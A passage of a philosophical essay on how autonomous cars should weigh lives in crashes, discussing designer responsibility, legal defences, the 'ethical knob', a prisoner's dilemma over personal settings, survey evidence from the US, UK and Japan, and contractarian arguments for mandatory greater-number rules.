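Finally, people test the software and decide whether to release it. Waymo says it deploys a new version only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk", and no instrument can measure what is unreasonable. Tesla replays old failures in its simulator. In one, a car drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the human driver had to intervene. Engineers ran newer software on the same scene and checked that it gave the pedestrian more room. They can also alter a recorded scene, for instance by making another vehicle cut in.

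Such a simulator provides the best reply to the objection from learned software. A company that has one can stage dilemma cases and watch what its cars do. If its engineers see the car steer into a cyclist to avoid a van, and the company releases the software anyway, it has accepted that behaviour even though nobody programmed it. If they never stage the case, the company has accepted not knowing what the car would do. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly concludes that designers and regulators are "effectively encoding a decision", whether explicitly or not.

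Nyholm reports a different objection from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash also has no time for a meaningful choice, so designers cannot build in any particular response. But the car probably has time to calculate. Tesla's network issues a command 36 times a second, and at 50 km/h a car covers less than 40 centimetres between commands. Tyres and brakes limit the car more than its computer does. And even if nobody explicitly programs how a car crashes, its general control setup determines this implicitly, as Hübner and White point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*.

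So a weaker version of the premise is defensible, namely that people chose the process that made the software and accepted the behaviour their tests revealed. But no test can cover every scene. When a car does something in a crash that nobody foresaw, the people who made it had accepted the risk of surprises, which is very different from choosing that the car should hit this particular person.

### Choosing a rule and choosing a verdict

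Even if the engineers wrote every line themselves, choosing a rule would not mean they had made the moral choice in each crash. When a legislature passes a sentencing law, a judge still decides whether a particular burglar goes to prison, and many of the legislators might be unhappy with the sentence. Similarly, an engineer who rates a serious injury at a tenth of a death has never thought about the road in the braking example. She may be dismayed to learn that her number made the car brake towards two pedestrians when it could have swerved into a wall.

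Lotteries are an even clearer case. A hospital that draws lots for its last ventilator makes a moral choice by deciding that chance is fairer than age or merit, but it does not choose which patient dies.

A judge, however, can hear argument, notice that the legislature never imagined a case like this one, and interpret the law accordingly, whereas a planner with fixed weights has no step at which it could do any of that. The planner is more like a tax table, where the legislature sets the rates and the rest is arithmetic. All the moral content of its choice of manoeuvre comes from the weights and the rule for combining them. The computation adds facts, such as the car's speed and the distance to the wall.

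Those facts do matter, because the engineer chose a conditional rule that the car should do whatever causes the least harm on these weights. Someone who has resolved always to save the greater number still has to count the people, and may be surprised by the answer. But counting the people does not mean reconsidering whether to save the greater number.

Learned software is a little more like the judge, because it can draw distinctions that its designers never drew, as with the puddle. But its decisions come without public reasons, and no one can appeal them before the car acts. Elluswamy says that engineers can ask Tesla's model in plain language why it did something, but a fluent explanation may not describe what actually produced the steering command.

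On balance, I do not think the premise survives in its original form.

Designers who adopt a rule are responsible for it and for any verdict they could have foreseen by testing it. This does not mean they chose, or would endorse, every verdict the rule produces.

### What "merely" adds

A car whose planner has fixed weights merely executes its designers' earlier choice in the sense that it makes no new moral judgment during the crash. But its computation still affects what it does. In the braking example, a car that counts only deaths would choose differently if the chance of hitting the pedestrians were slightly lower, and the designers cannot know that chance years ahead.

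A choice made in advance is not necessarily a lesser kind of moral choice, though the word "merely" often implies that too. A tax office merely executes a statute when it works out a bill, but nobody thinks the bill is unfair for that reason, because its fairness depends on the statute. Likewise, a utilitarian could accept the whole prior-choice argument and still hold that the designers chose correctly. The argument shows that justifying what the car does requires justifying its weights, but it leaves open whether they can be justified.

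A human driver's reflex is hardly a purer example of moral choice than the car's response. When someone swerves without thinking, their reaction depends on their habits, their driving lessons and how well they slept, and nobody shaped these with the people on the pavement in mind.

Nyholm and Smids list several differences between planning and such a reaction. A person at a trolley switch is alone, must act at once and may consider only a few stipulated facts. Rules for cars should come from negotiation among many parties, including citizens, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and manufacturers, who have time and can consider anything they think relevant. In a footnote, they add that these differences may justify different moral standards. Minimising the expected number of deaths could be a sensible aim for planners even if it is a poor standard for judging how a frightened driver behaved. They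 also think that planners who decline to decide would knowingly give up their responsibility to control what happens in traffic.

All this favours the designers' choice over the driver's reflex, provided that the choice is made calmly and publicly. The negotiation that Nyholm and Smids describe is mostly an ideal. Companies now set the penalties and select the data, and they publish outlines rather than numbers. Their mistakes also affect more vehicles than one driver's bad reflex does. Elluswamy put the number of vehicles with Tesla's self-driving software at 1.3 million, most of them with a human supervising.

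### The driver's excuses and the programmer's

Having time to think is also a legal disadvantage. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) compare a human driver with a programmer in three crash scenarios. They assume the driver did nothing to create the danger and ask whether the law could accept staying on course.

| If the car stays on course | If it swerves | Driver who stays on course | Programmer who makes the car stay on course |
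|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians die | One passer-by dies | Justifiable, as letting people die rather than wilfully killing | Doubtful |
| One pedestrian dies | The person in the car dies | Justifiable by necessity | Depends on the jurisdiction |
| Several pedestrians die | The person in the car dies | Justifiable by necessity | Not justifiable anywhere |

In the first scenario, the driver can appeal to the difference between acting and failing to act, but the programmer cannot. Programming the car to go straight and kill more people is as deliberate a choice as programming it to swerve and kill fewer.

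Even the driver's appeal to omission is open to question. If Thomson is right that a motorist whose brakes have failed still kills the people ahead if he does nothing, the driver's legal excuse may have little moral basis, and the programmer loses less by lacking it than it first appears.

In the other two scenarios, the driver relies on the defence of necessity. Its details vary between countries, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The person must have faced a present danger of serious bodily harm that they did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid, and their action must have been proportionate to that danger. Several deaths are not obviously proportionate to a threat to one driver, but Contissa and colleagues think the defence would cover a driver who kills many pedestrians to save himself.

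The programmer is in no danger, and it is controversial whether the defence extends to someone who kills one person to rescue another. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio rejects utilitarian programming because, he argues, the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others. Where the law forbids such killing, a programmer who has to choose between one pedestrian and one passenger may have no lawful option, since a rule favouring either one would be arbitrary.

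The third scenario may be worse. Contissa and colleagues hold that no jurisdiction could accept a program that kills several pedestrians to save one passenger. If Santoni de Sio is also right, the law would reject a program that kills the passenger to save the pedestrians as well. Such a law is workable for drivers because courts excuse them afterwards. But a manufacturer has to program the car's behaviour before selling it, so it would need legislators to specify what they will permit.

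The comparison assumes a programmer who writes "stay on course" and knows what that instruction means. With learned software, a prosecutor might find no such person. For example, a network might learn to protect the passenger by copying human drivers in emergencies. The law excuses those drivers because they were afraid for their lives, but nobody at the company was afraid when they trained the network. The natural charge against the company would be careless training or testing, since it would be hard to show that anyone there had deliberately chosen the victim.

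### Who answers for the outcome

Nyholm and Smids distinguish forward-looking responsibility, for shaping what will happen, from backward-looking responsibility, for what has already happened. The two can fall on different people. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* similarly tells students that the person whose job is to stop something going wrong is not always the one held to account if it does.

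Drivers are now usually held responsible for road accidents after they happen. Nyholm and Smids expect self-driving cars to shift this responsibility towards manufacturers, who would then both answer for crashes and have the power to prevent them. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) gives one reason for the shift. A human driver can decide on the spot whether breaking a traffic rule is worth the risk of a fine, but developers have to set an autonomous vehicle's general rules when they build it.

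Companies have responded to crashes in different ways. Nyholm recalls that Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its experimental cars collided with a bus in 2016, and promised to improve how its software predicted what buses would do. Later that year, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white truck that its sensors had not distinguished from the bright sky, killing the person in the car. Tesla denied all responsibility but promised better sensors. In 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended testing there and offered her family a settlement, which Nyholm regards as an attempt to evade legal accountability.

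These three cases show that someone can be responsible for a crash without having chosen a victim in advance. Nobody at Tesla had decided that the car should hit white trucks, yet it was reasonable to ask whether the company should have tested for them. All three cars had a person at the wheel, however, so the cases do not show who would be responsible for a crash with nobody at the wheel.

A crash may be impossible to trace to one decision when some engineers chose the data, others set the penalties and others approved the release. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* suggests that courts could learn from asbestos cases. Where several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and nobody could prove whose fibres caused the cancer, English courts have held employers liable for materially increasing the risk. A court could treat a car company and its suppliers similarly, without identifying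 which training example made the car swerve.

Nyholm quotes the philosopher Allen Wood's view that the real moral issue in many trolley cases is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. For cars, this includes decisions about where they operate and how fast they go. Running shuttles past a school at 50 km/h instead of 30 probably affects more lives than adjusting the weights for a dilemma case.

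Manufacturers could still leave the choice to the car's user. The philosopher Jason Millar, who describes technologies as moral proxies, thinks designers should do so where they reasonably can, and Contissa and colleagues imagine a dashboard knob for making the choice.

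## Whether passengers should choose the setting

Millar defends leaving the choice to users by analogy with medicine. A patient who is too ill to speak may have a moral proxy, often a relative, who makes treatment decisions for her. Millar argues that a device can also be a moral proxy. An implanted defibrillator will try to restart a failing heart only if it has been left on, so choosing its setting means deciding whether to resuscitate the patient. Doctors used to make such decisions for their patients, but medical ethics now considers that paternalistic and requires the patient's informed consent.

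In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Millar imagines an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road. A child trips and falls just in front of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar argues that this is an end-of-life decision for the passenger. If engineers have programmed the car always to protect its passenger, the car acts as the engineers' proxy, and a passenger who would have died for the child gets no say. Millar considers this paternalistic even if the engineers choose what the passenger would have chosen. But designers need not ask passengers about every decision, just as doctors need explicit consent only for sufficiently serious treatments.

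The analogy is imperfect because a cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy is deciding about her own life, while the passenger in the tunnel case is also deciding about the child's. Under medical ethics, patients may refuse treatment but may not demand a stranger's kidney. Taken strictly, then, the analogy supports a right to count one's own life for less than other people's, but not for more. Even that right is harder to defend when a second person is in the car, who may not want to hit the wall.

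*Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020) defends choice more broadly. It argues that passengers should also control ordinary matters, such as whether the car takes the route with the lowest emissions, stops for animals or slows down to let another vehicle join a busy road. Its main reason is autonomy, which it defines as the authority to make decisions of practical importance to one's own life. Autonomy is a good reason to let passengers choose their route, but in a dilemma case the pedestrian could appeal to the same principle.

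### How the ethical knob works

The knob that Contissa and colleagues imagine has three modes:

- In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its own passengers if that will save someone else.
- In impartial mode, everyone's life counts equally and the car minimises the number of deaths.
- In egoistic mode, the car always saves its own passengers.

A passenger could change the mode from trip to trip, for instance when bringing a child along.

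These modes are enough if the car knows who will die. To deal with risks, Contissa and colleagues let the knob turn continuously. Its position $x$, between 0 and 1, is the moral weight of the passenger's life, and the weight of a third party's life is $1 - x$. If swerving endangers only the passenger and going straight endangers only the third party, the car compares

$$D_{\text{swerve}} = x \, p_{\text{passenger}} \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{straight}} = (1 - x)\, p_{\text{third party}}$$

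where each $p$ is that person's chance of dying. It takes the manoeuvre with the lower "disutility" $D$.

In their example, the passenger sets the knob to 0.6, which gives the passenger's life a weight of 0.6 and the third party's a weight of 0.4. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing the third party. The disutilities are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the third party's risk is 0.7 instead, the disutility of going straight falls to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the car goes straight.

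| Weight of passenger's life | Third party's risk if the car goes straight | Disutility of swerving | Disutility of going straight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Go straight |
| 0.5 (impartial) | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerve |

Rearranging the comparison makes the rule easier to understand. The car swerves whenever

$$\frac{x}{1-x} < \frac{p_{\text{third party}}}{p_{\text{passenger}}}$$

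The left side is the weight given to the passenger's life divided by the weight given to the third party's, which is 1.5 at a setting of 0.6. The right side is the third party's risk of death divided by the passenger's, which is 1.8 when the third party's risk is 0.9 and 1.4 when it is 0.7.

If several people are at risk, the car multiplies each disutility by the number of people who face it. With four passengers and two third parties in the original example, swerving has a total disutility of 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 and going straight has a total of 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so the car goes straight.

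Extreme settings have ugly results. A passenger who turns the knob to 0.95 counts her own life 19 times as much as a stranger's. Her car would kill a pedestrian to spare her a 10% risk of death. At 0.99, it would do so to spare her a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this, and they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

### What the knob leaves to designers

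In the general formula for expected harm, the knob sets only the weight of the people in the car relative to everyone else. Designers still have to supply the other values, including how much an injury counts relative to a death.

The knob also has no effect when no passenger is at risk. If a car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, and neither collision would hurt anyone inside, Contissa and colleagues hold that the car should minimise deaths in every mode. The knob likewise has no effect in an empty car, such as a taxi on its way to pick someone up.

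Minimising deaths is itself a choice of principle, as another example from Contissa and colleagues shows. If the car goes straight, one pedestrian has a 0.9 chance of dying. If it swerves, three passers-by each have a 0.6 chance. A utilitarian car goes straight, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1.8. A car that minimises the highest individual risk swerves, because 0.6 is less than 0.9. Contissa and colleagues find the swerve counterintuitive, since someone equally likely to be any of the four people would face a 22.5% risk if the car went straight and a 45% risk if it swerved. They are probably right about this case, but no passenger chose between the two principles.

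The knob also poses an engineering problem. In the Munich planner, engineers could connect it to the weight on the risk to the car's own passengers. An end-to-end neural network contains no such number, so its makers would have to train it to respond to a setting, or train a separate version for each setting, and then check in a simulator whether the setting had any effect.

### The prisoner's dilemma

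Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object to personal ethics settings, under which each passenger or owner chooses how the vehicle weighs lives. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they argue that such settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

Suppose Anna and Ben ride in separate cars, and each can choose an impartial or a selfish setting. The invented numbers below are their chances of dying in a dilemma case, in deaths per million journeys.

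| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car is impartial** | Anna 2, Ben 2 | Anna 4, Ben 1 |
| **Anna's car is selfish** | Anna 1, Ben 4 | Anna 3, Ben 3 |

If Ben's car is impartial, Anna can cut her risk from 2 to 1 by choosing the selfish setting. If his car is selfish, she can cut it from 4 to 3. So the selfish setting is safer for Anna whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. They both choose it and each face a risk of 3, although they would each face only 2 if both chose the impartial setting.

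Promises would not help much, because Anna would still be safer if she broke hers. Gogoll and Müller expect even people who start with an impartial setting to switch once they notice selfish riders taking advantage of them. They conclude that the state should impose one setting on everyone.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises their model, which has three people in two cars. It gives 1 expected death under the mandatory setting and 1.5 under selfish settings. These figures fit a crash between a car carrying two people and a car carrying one, where each car is equally likely to be the one that can save its occupants by sacrificing those in the other. An impartial rule always sacrifices the person travelling alone. With selfish settings, one person dies half the time and two die the other half. Someone equally likely to be any of the three therefore has a one in three chance of dying under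 the impartial rule and one in two under selfish settings.

### Whether traffic fits the game

The argument depends on the order of the numbers in the table, and there is little evidence for that order. Some comes from Geisslinger's simulations, in which the selfish planner reduced harm to its own car by about 4% and increased harm to everyone else by about 18%, compared with the purely utilitarian planner. The game predicts this pattern when one car turns selfish. But no other road user in those simulations had a selfish setting, so the results cannot show how much everyone would lose if all cars were selfish.

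Pedestrians are a bigger problem for the argument because, unlike Anna and Ben, they have no setting to choose. Bracanović quotes an example in which two companies sell cars that each eliminate 80% of road deaths. One company's cars split the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, while the other's kill nine pedestrians for every passenger. If there were 100 deaths before, the first company's cars would kill 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians, and the second company's would kill 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians.

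If everyone buys from the second company, the total danger is the same, but people who always ride are better off because the danger has moved onto people who walk. This is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller's argument from self-interest works for crashes between cars, and for people who expect to spend about as much time walking in front of cars as riding in them. It gives people who always ride no reason to give up a selfish setting that mostly endangers pedestrians, so the objection to that setting has to be that it is unfair.

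The game also assumes that people care only about their own risk. Some people would rather die than kill a child, and for them the selfish setting is not the better option even if it is safer. In an experiment that Boshammer and Stephan ran with colleagues, participants showed "a surprisingly high willingness to sacrifice themselves to save others". How many prospective users of autonomous vehicles are like this is an empirical question.

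### What Americans said they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. The surveys described cars that could kill their passengers to save pedestrians, and asked what such cars should do and whether people would buy them. They recruited a total of 1,928 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each.

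| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy the car, with a family member riding in it? | Median of 50 out of 100 if it protects passengers, 19 if it minimises deaths |
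| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such a sacrifice when it saves ten people? | Average agreement of about 40 out of 100 |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a car if the government regulated this? | Median of 21 out of 100, against 59 without regulation |

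Approval of sacrificing the passenger rose with the number of pedestrians it would save. Participants in the third survey still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale when they imagined a family member in the car with them, but they did not want to buy a car that would sacrifice them.

People want others to ride in impartial cars but want a protective car for themselves, as Gogoll and Müller's game predicts. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Most of their participants disapproved of the obvious remedy, a law requiring impartial cars, and said they would be less likely to buy a car under such a law.

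The reluctance to buy is less uniform than the headline result suggests. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the impartial car. Cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, so most trips are made alone. An impartial car carrying four people is also less likely to sacrifice them, because it would do so only to save at least four people outside. And the surveys described certain deaths, whereas a real buyer would face a tiny change in an already small risk.

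Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, deny that what people think right conflicts with what they would buy. In their example, a trolley is heading for five strangers, and a bystander could divert it onto a track where it would kill the bystander's own four children. Most people think the bystander may leave the trolley on its course. Furey and Hill infer that ordinary morality allows people to favour their families, so a parent who buys a protective car may be doing nothing wrong.

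The third survey counts against this, because its participants rated sacrificing a family member as the more moral option. However, an act can be less moral than the alternative and still be permissible, and Bonnefon and colleagues did not ask whether buying the protective car would be wrong. Even if Furey and Hill are right about permissibility, the prisoner's dilemma remains, because parents who each protect their own children could together make all their children less safe.

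### Britain and Japan

Later research complicates the American findings. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022). They asked participants to imagine that driverless cars cost the same as ordinary ones and were much safer, and offered them three programs: save the occupants, save the pedestrians, or save the greatest number.

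| Program people would choose to buy | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the greatest number | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save the pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save the occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Save the occupants, if young family members often ride in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
| Save the pedestrians, if young family members often walk | 50% | 74.3% |

Fewer than a quarter of people in either country chose the selfish program when the question did not mention family. These answers, especially the Japanese ones, do not fit Bracanović's assumption that personal settings would be predominantly selfish, which he based partly on a poll in which 64% of people said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. But when Takaguchi and colleagues mentioned young relatives in the car, the share choosing the selfish program more than doubled in both countries, and real buyers with children would think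 of them without being prompted.

A pricing exercise gave a similar result. When the researchers had people choose between cars at different prices, the average British participant disliked a switch from saving the greatest number to saving the occupants as much as a price rise of about £3,170. In Japan the figure was about £6,470. However, a survey of 580 people in China, which Takaguchi and colleagues cite, found that respondents would pay more for a car that protected its occupants.

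People were less likely to say they would buy a driverless car when all cars had to run the same program, whichever program it was. In the UK, 74% said they were likely to buy one when the question did not mention its program, but only 47% did when all cars had to save their occupants. In Japan, the share fell from 82% to 60% when all cars had to save pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting buyers choose the program would lead to the most sales.

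That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they never asked how likely people would be to buy a car with a choice of programs. They asked the baseline question before describing the programs, so thinking about fatal crashes may have caused part of the fall. A better figure is the share of people willing to buy under at least one of the three mandatory programs, about 77% in the UK and 79% in Japan. These figures do suggest that choice would attract more buyers, at least if they did not mind how other people's cars were set.

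The number of autonomous cars sold could affect road deaths more than their settings do. Suppose a country would have 1,000 road deaths a year if humans drove every car, 100 if every car were autonomous with an impartial setting, and 105 if every car were autonomous with a selfish setting. These numbers are invented, but the small gap between 100 and 105 is plausible because dilemma cases are rare. If buyers can choose the setting, and 80% of cars become autonomous with the selfish setting, 200 + 84 = 284 people die each year. If a rule requiring the impartial setting keeps the share of autonomous cars down to 60%, 400 + 60 = 460 people die.

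Takaguchi and colleagues describe a utility paradox, in which a rule for saving the most lives in crashes could increase total deaths by putting off buyers. The paradox disappears once nearly every car is autonomous, since 105 deaths are then worse than 100. They therefore suggest that a country could start with personal settings and impose a single rule later.

All this evidence concerns buying a car. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that autonomous vehicles already operate in some US cities. Many of them are taxis. Someone hailing a taxi is unlikely to compare crash settings, and the company could decide not to offer any. If most people first use the technology as taxi passengers, an impartial rule may cause far fewer deaths than the surveys imply.

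### People who never agreed

Bracanović objects that personal settings endanger people who have not consented. A customer can presume that a courier agrees to deliver a pizza, because the courier is paid to, but not that the courier agrees to be run over so that the customer's car can avoid hitting the back of a truck.

Bracanović describes this as using the courier merely as a means. In the narrow sense of "using", that is true only if the car relies on the courier's body to slow it down, though any collision still harms him without his consent. But an impartial car, or one that brakes in a straight line, can also kill someone without their consent. Bracanović accepts this about impartial cars and rejects mandatory settings as well. The special problem with personal settings is that the person who benefits from the rule also chooses it.

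This makes partiality harder to defend in a setting than in an emergency. Few people would condemn a frightened father for steering away from a wall with his daughter in the car. But a passenger who sets the knob to 0.95 before driving off is adopting a policy towards every stranger the car will meet. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) found across seven studies that people's personal perspective, meaning where they imagined themselves in the dilemma, biased their decisions, so a system that asks only passengers will reflect passengers' bias.

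Some settings would be worse than selfish ones, and Bracanović worries about passengers who want their cars to take account of race, sex, ethnicity or age. Soltanzadeh and colleagues reply that regulators should ban such options, much as they require seat belts, because protecting people from serious harm outweighs a minor loss of freedom. The simple knob avoids the problem because it gives everyone outside the car the same weight. The objection applies to more elaborate menus, and each option that regulators remove from them leaves passengers with less of the moral choice.

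### Who answers for the setting

The Conversation's *Self driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* suggests that carmakers could shift liability to owners by letting them decide what the car does in an accident. Lin (2014) warns in *Here's a terrible idea* that users may then be solely responsible.

Contissa and colleagues think a passenger whose own life was at risk might, like a driver, escape punishment through the defence of necessity. They think she could still have to compensate the victim's family, and that insurers would probably charge more for egoistic settings. A manufacturer that allowed an illegal setting would share the liability.

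Soltanzadeh and colleagues count clearer responsibility as an advantage of ethics settings. They worry about a "responsibility gap", which arises when somebody could have prevented a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. They give the example of a society that reasonably decides not to require lightning rods because storms are so rare. If lightning then kills people whom a rod would have saved, neither the builder nor the lawmakers did anything wrong. With ethics settings, manufacturers would be responsible for providing the options and users for choosing among them.

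This narrows the gap only if users understand what they choose. In the knob example, with the third party's risk at 0.9, the car swerves at any setting below about 0.64 and goes straight at any setting above it. Hardly anyone could say in advance whether they wanted 0.62 or 0.66. A passenger who picks one of these numbers knows even less about which crashes it will affect than the engineer who chose how many injuries equal a death, because the engineer has a simulator. Millar's standard of informed consent would require companies to show passengers what each setting does, perhaps with simulated crashes, before asking them to choose. A menu that passengers click through without understanding it would mainly protect the manufacturer.

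### Defaults and limits

Many people would never change the setting, so the default matters. Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, draws on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Formosa favours a hybrid in which the state mandates default settings and users have limited control.

For example, regulators could set the ethical knob to 0.5 by default and cap it at 0.6, so that a passenger's life could count at most one and a half times as much as a stranger's. The car would no longer kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death, since 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 is far less than 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Regulators could still allow people travelling alone to choose altruistic settings below 0.5, so the passenger in Millar's tunnel case could choose to die to save the child.

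The limit would reduce the prisoner's dilemma without removing it. Anna would still be slightly safer at 0.6 than at 0.5 whatever Ben did, so passengers who chose selfishly would all pick the limit. Those who did not think about it would stay at the default. Regulators would have set both numbers.

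## Whether the state should require cars to save the greater number

A legislature could go further than a default and a limit by prescribing one way of weighing lives for every car. In the best-known proposal for a mandatory ethics setting, cars always save the greater number, even if that kills their own passengers. Gogoll and Müller see this rule as the way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Bracanović quotes their maxim, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" A single rule would also stop companies from charging extra for protection. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* warns that manufacturers might otherwise sell more self-protective software to wealthier customers.

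### Agreeing to a rule before the crash

Gogoll and Müller reached their maxim through a contractarian argument, which justifies a rule by showing that self-interested people would have agreed to it beforehand. Suppose a driverless shuttle with three passengers is about to kill a pedestrian and can avoid her only by swerving into a wall, which would kill all three. Someone equally likely to be any of these four people has a 1/4 chance of dying if the shuttle saves the greater number, 3/4 if it saves the smaller number, and 1/2 if it tosses a coin. He would therefore prefer that it save the greater number, even if he cared only about himself.

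The pedestrian whom the shuttle kills gains nothing from this. Contractarians answer that the rule should be judged by the risk she faced when people adopted it. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a traveller who flies from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat. The choice is prudent even if the plane crashes and a colleague who takes the boat has a pleasant journey. The article uses this example to defend introducing autonomous vehicles at all. A rule about whom the vehicles should hit needs more defence, because it can move risk from some people to others.

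John Rawls used a similar idea, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their position in society. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, report seven experiments with 6,261 people. Participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then responded to an ordinary version of the same dilemma. This exercise led them to make more utilitarian choices, including about policy for autonomous vehicles. So people tend to follow the contractarian reasoning when asked to imagine themselves behind the veil, though that does not prove that this is the right way to choose.

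Philosophers also disagree about what people would choose behind the veil. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben that makes a car do what rational people would choose there, which Leben takes to be maximin. In the shuttle case, maximin gives no answer, because someone dies either way. If swerving would instead paralyse the three passengers, maximin would require sparing the pedestrian. A utilitarian who counted paralysis as half as bad as death would kill her, since three paralysed passengers would count as 1.5 deaths. People behind the veil would choose Gogoll and Müller's maxim only if they cared more about their average prospects than about the worst that could happen to them.

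### People who already know their role

Most people know something about which of the four they are likely to be. Someone who always rides in shuttles, or never does, faces very different odds.

| Person | Chance of dying if the shuttle saves the greater number | Chance of dying if it saves the smaller number |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any of the four | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Always rides | 0 | 1 |
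| Never rides | 1 | 0 |

More generally, suppose a person is in the smaller group in a share $q$ of the dilemmas that involve her. If one group or the other must die, she dies in a share $q$ of these cases under the greater-number rule and in half of them under a coin toss. The rule makes her safer than a coin toss would only if $q$ is below 1/2.

The average $q$ is below 1/2 whenever the groups are unequal, because more people are in the larger group. But a cleaner who walks home alone past full shuttles every night may have a $q$ close to 1. In a city where most cars carry one person and the dangerous places are crowded crossings, commuters who ride alone would be worse off.

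The cleaner may still be safer than she is today if autonomous vehicles brake better than human drivers, but she would get that benefit without the greater-number rule. Hölzer warns that a system that minimises the total number of crashes could shift danger from people in vehicles to vulnerable road users.

A contractarian can reply that the veil should also hide whether people ride. The cleaner would then accept the rule, because she would not know that she was the cleaner. But this changes the argument, because Gogoll and Müller wanted to show that a mandatory setting is in people's own interest, and it is not in the cleaner's. The thicker veil supports only the claim that the rule is fair to her, and she could reasonably ask why a choice she would have made in ignorance should bind her now that she knows her position.

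### The separateness of persons

Rawls himself rejected utilitarianism, and Bracanović quotes his complaint that it disregards "the distinction between persons". Someone who has a tooth pulled suffers now and benefits later, so the benefit can make up for the pain. When a car kills one person to save three, nobody can make it up to the one who died. On Rawls's view, utilitarians who add up the four lives treat them like parts of a single life.

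Contractarians reply that the exchange happens within each life. Each person accepts some risk of dying in the smaller group in return for a larger reduction in the risk of dying in the larger one. This is a good answer for everyone whose $q$ is below 1/2, but it fails for the cleaner, who bears extra risk only for other people's benefit.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a rule by people's prospects or by its outcomes, even when it improves everyone's prospects. Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that judging principles only by people's prospects beforehand leads to objectionable rules, while judging them only by outcomes leads to counterintuitive conclusions about risks that a society imposes on its members. Suikkanen proposes considering both the harms that people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with. On this view, a pedestrian killed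 under the greater-number rule would presumably still have a complaint, but the rule's defenders could weigh it against the greater danger that other people would have faced without the rule.

In 1975, the philosopher John Harris described an example of an objectionable rule, which he called the "survival lottery". Everyone has a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more dying patients but no organs are available, a computer picks a healthy person at random. Doctors then kill that person and give the organs to the patients.

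Suppose that 50 people in every million die each year for lack of an organ, and that one donor can save five. The lottery would kill 10 people to save those 50, so each person's average risk would fall from 50 in a million to 10 in a million. Someone choosing behind the veil by average risk would accept the lottery for the same reason they would accept the shuttle rule. If the lottery is still wrong, lowering everyone's risk is not enough to justify a rule for killing people, and defenders of a mandatory setting have to explain how cars differ.

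### The driver and the surgeon

Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting that saves the greater number is too similar to a case by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. In Harman's case, five hospital patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man who has come in for routine tests is a match for all of them. A surgeon can save the five by cutting him up. Bracanović argues that the man dies only because he happened to be in that hospital that day, and that a mandatory setting would likewise kill a pedestrian because she happened to cross a particular street when other people outnumbered her.

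This resemblance is real but proves little, because chance decides who dies in almost every road accident. A car that always braked in its lane would also kill people who happened to be in front of it. The surgeon's act is so shocking because he needs the man's body to save the others, whereas swerving would save the same people even if the pedestrian were not there.

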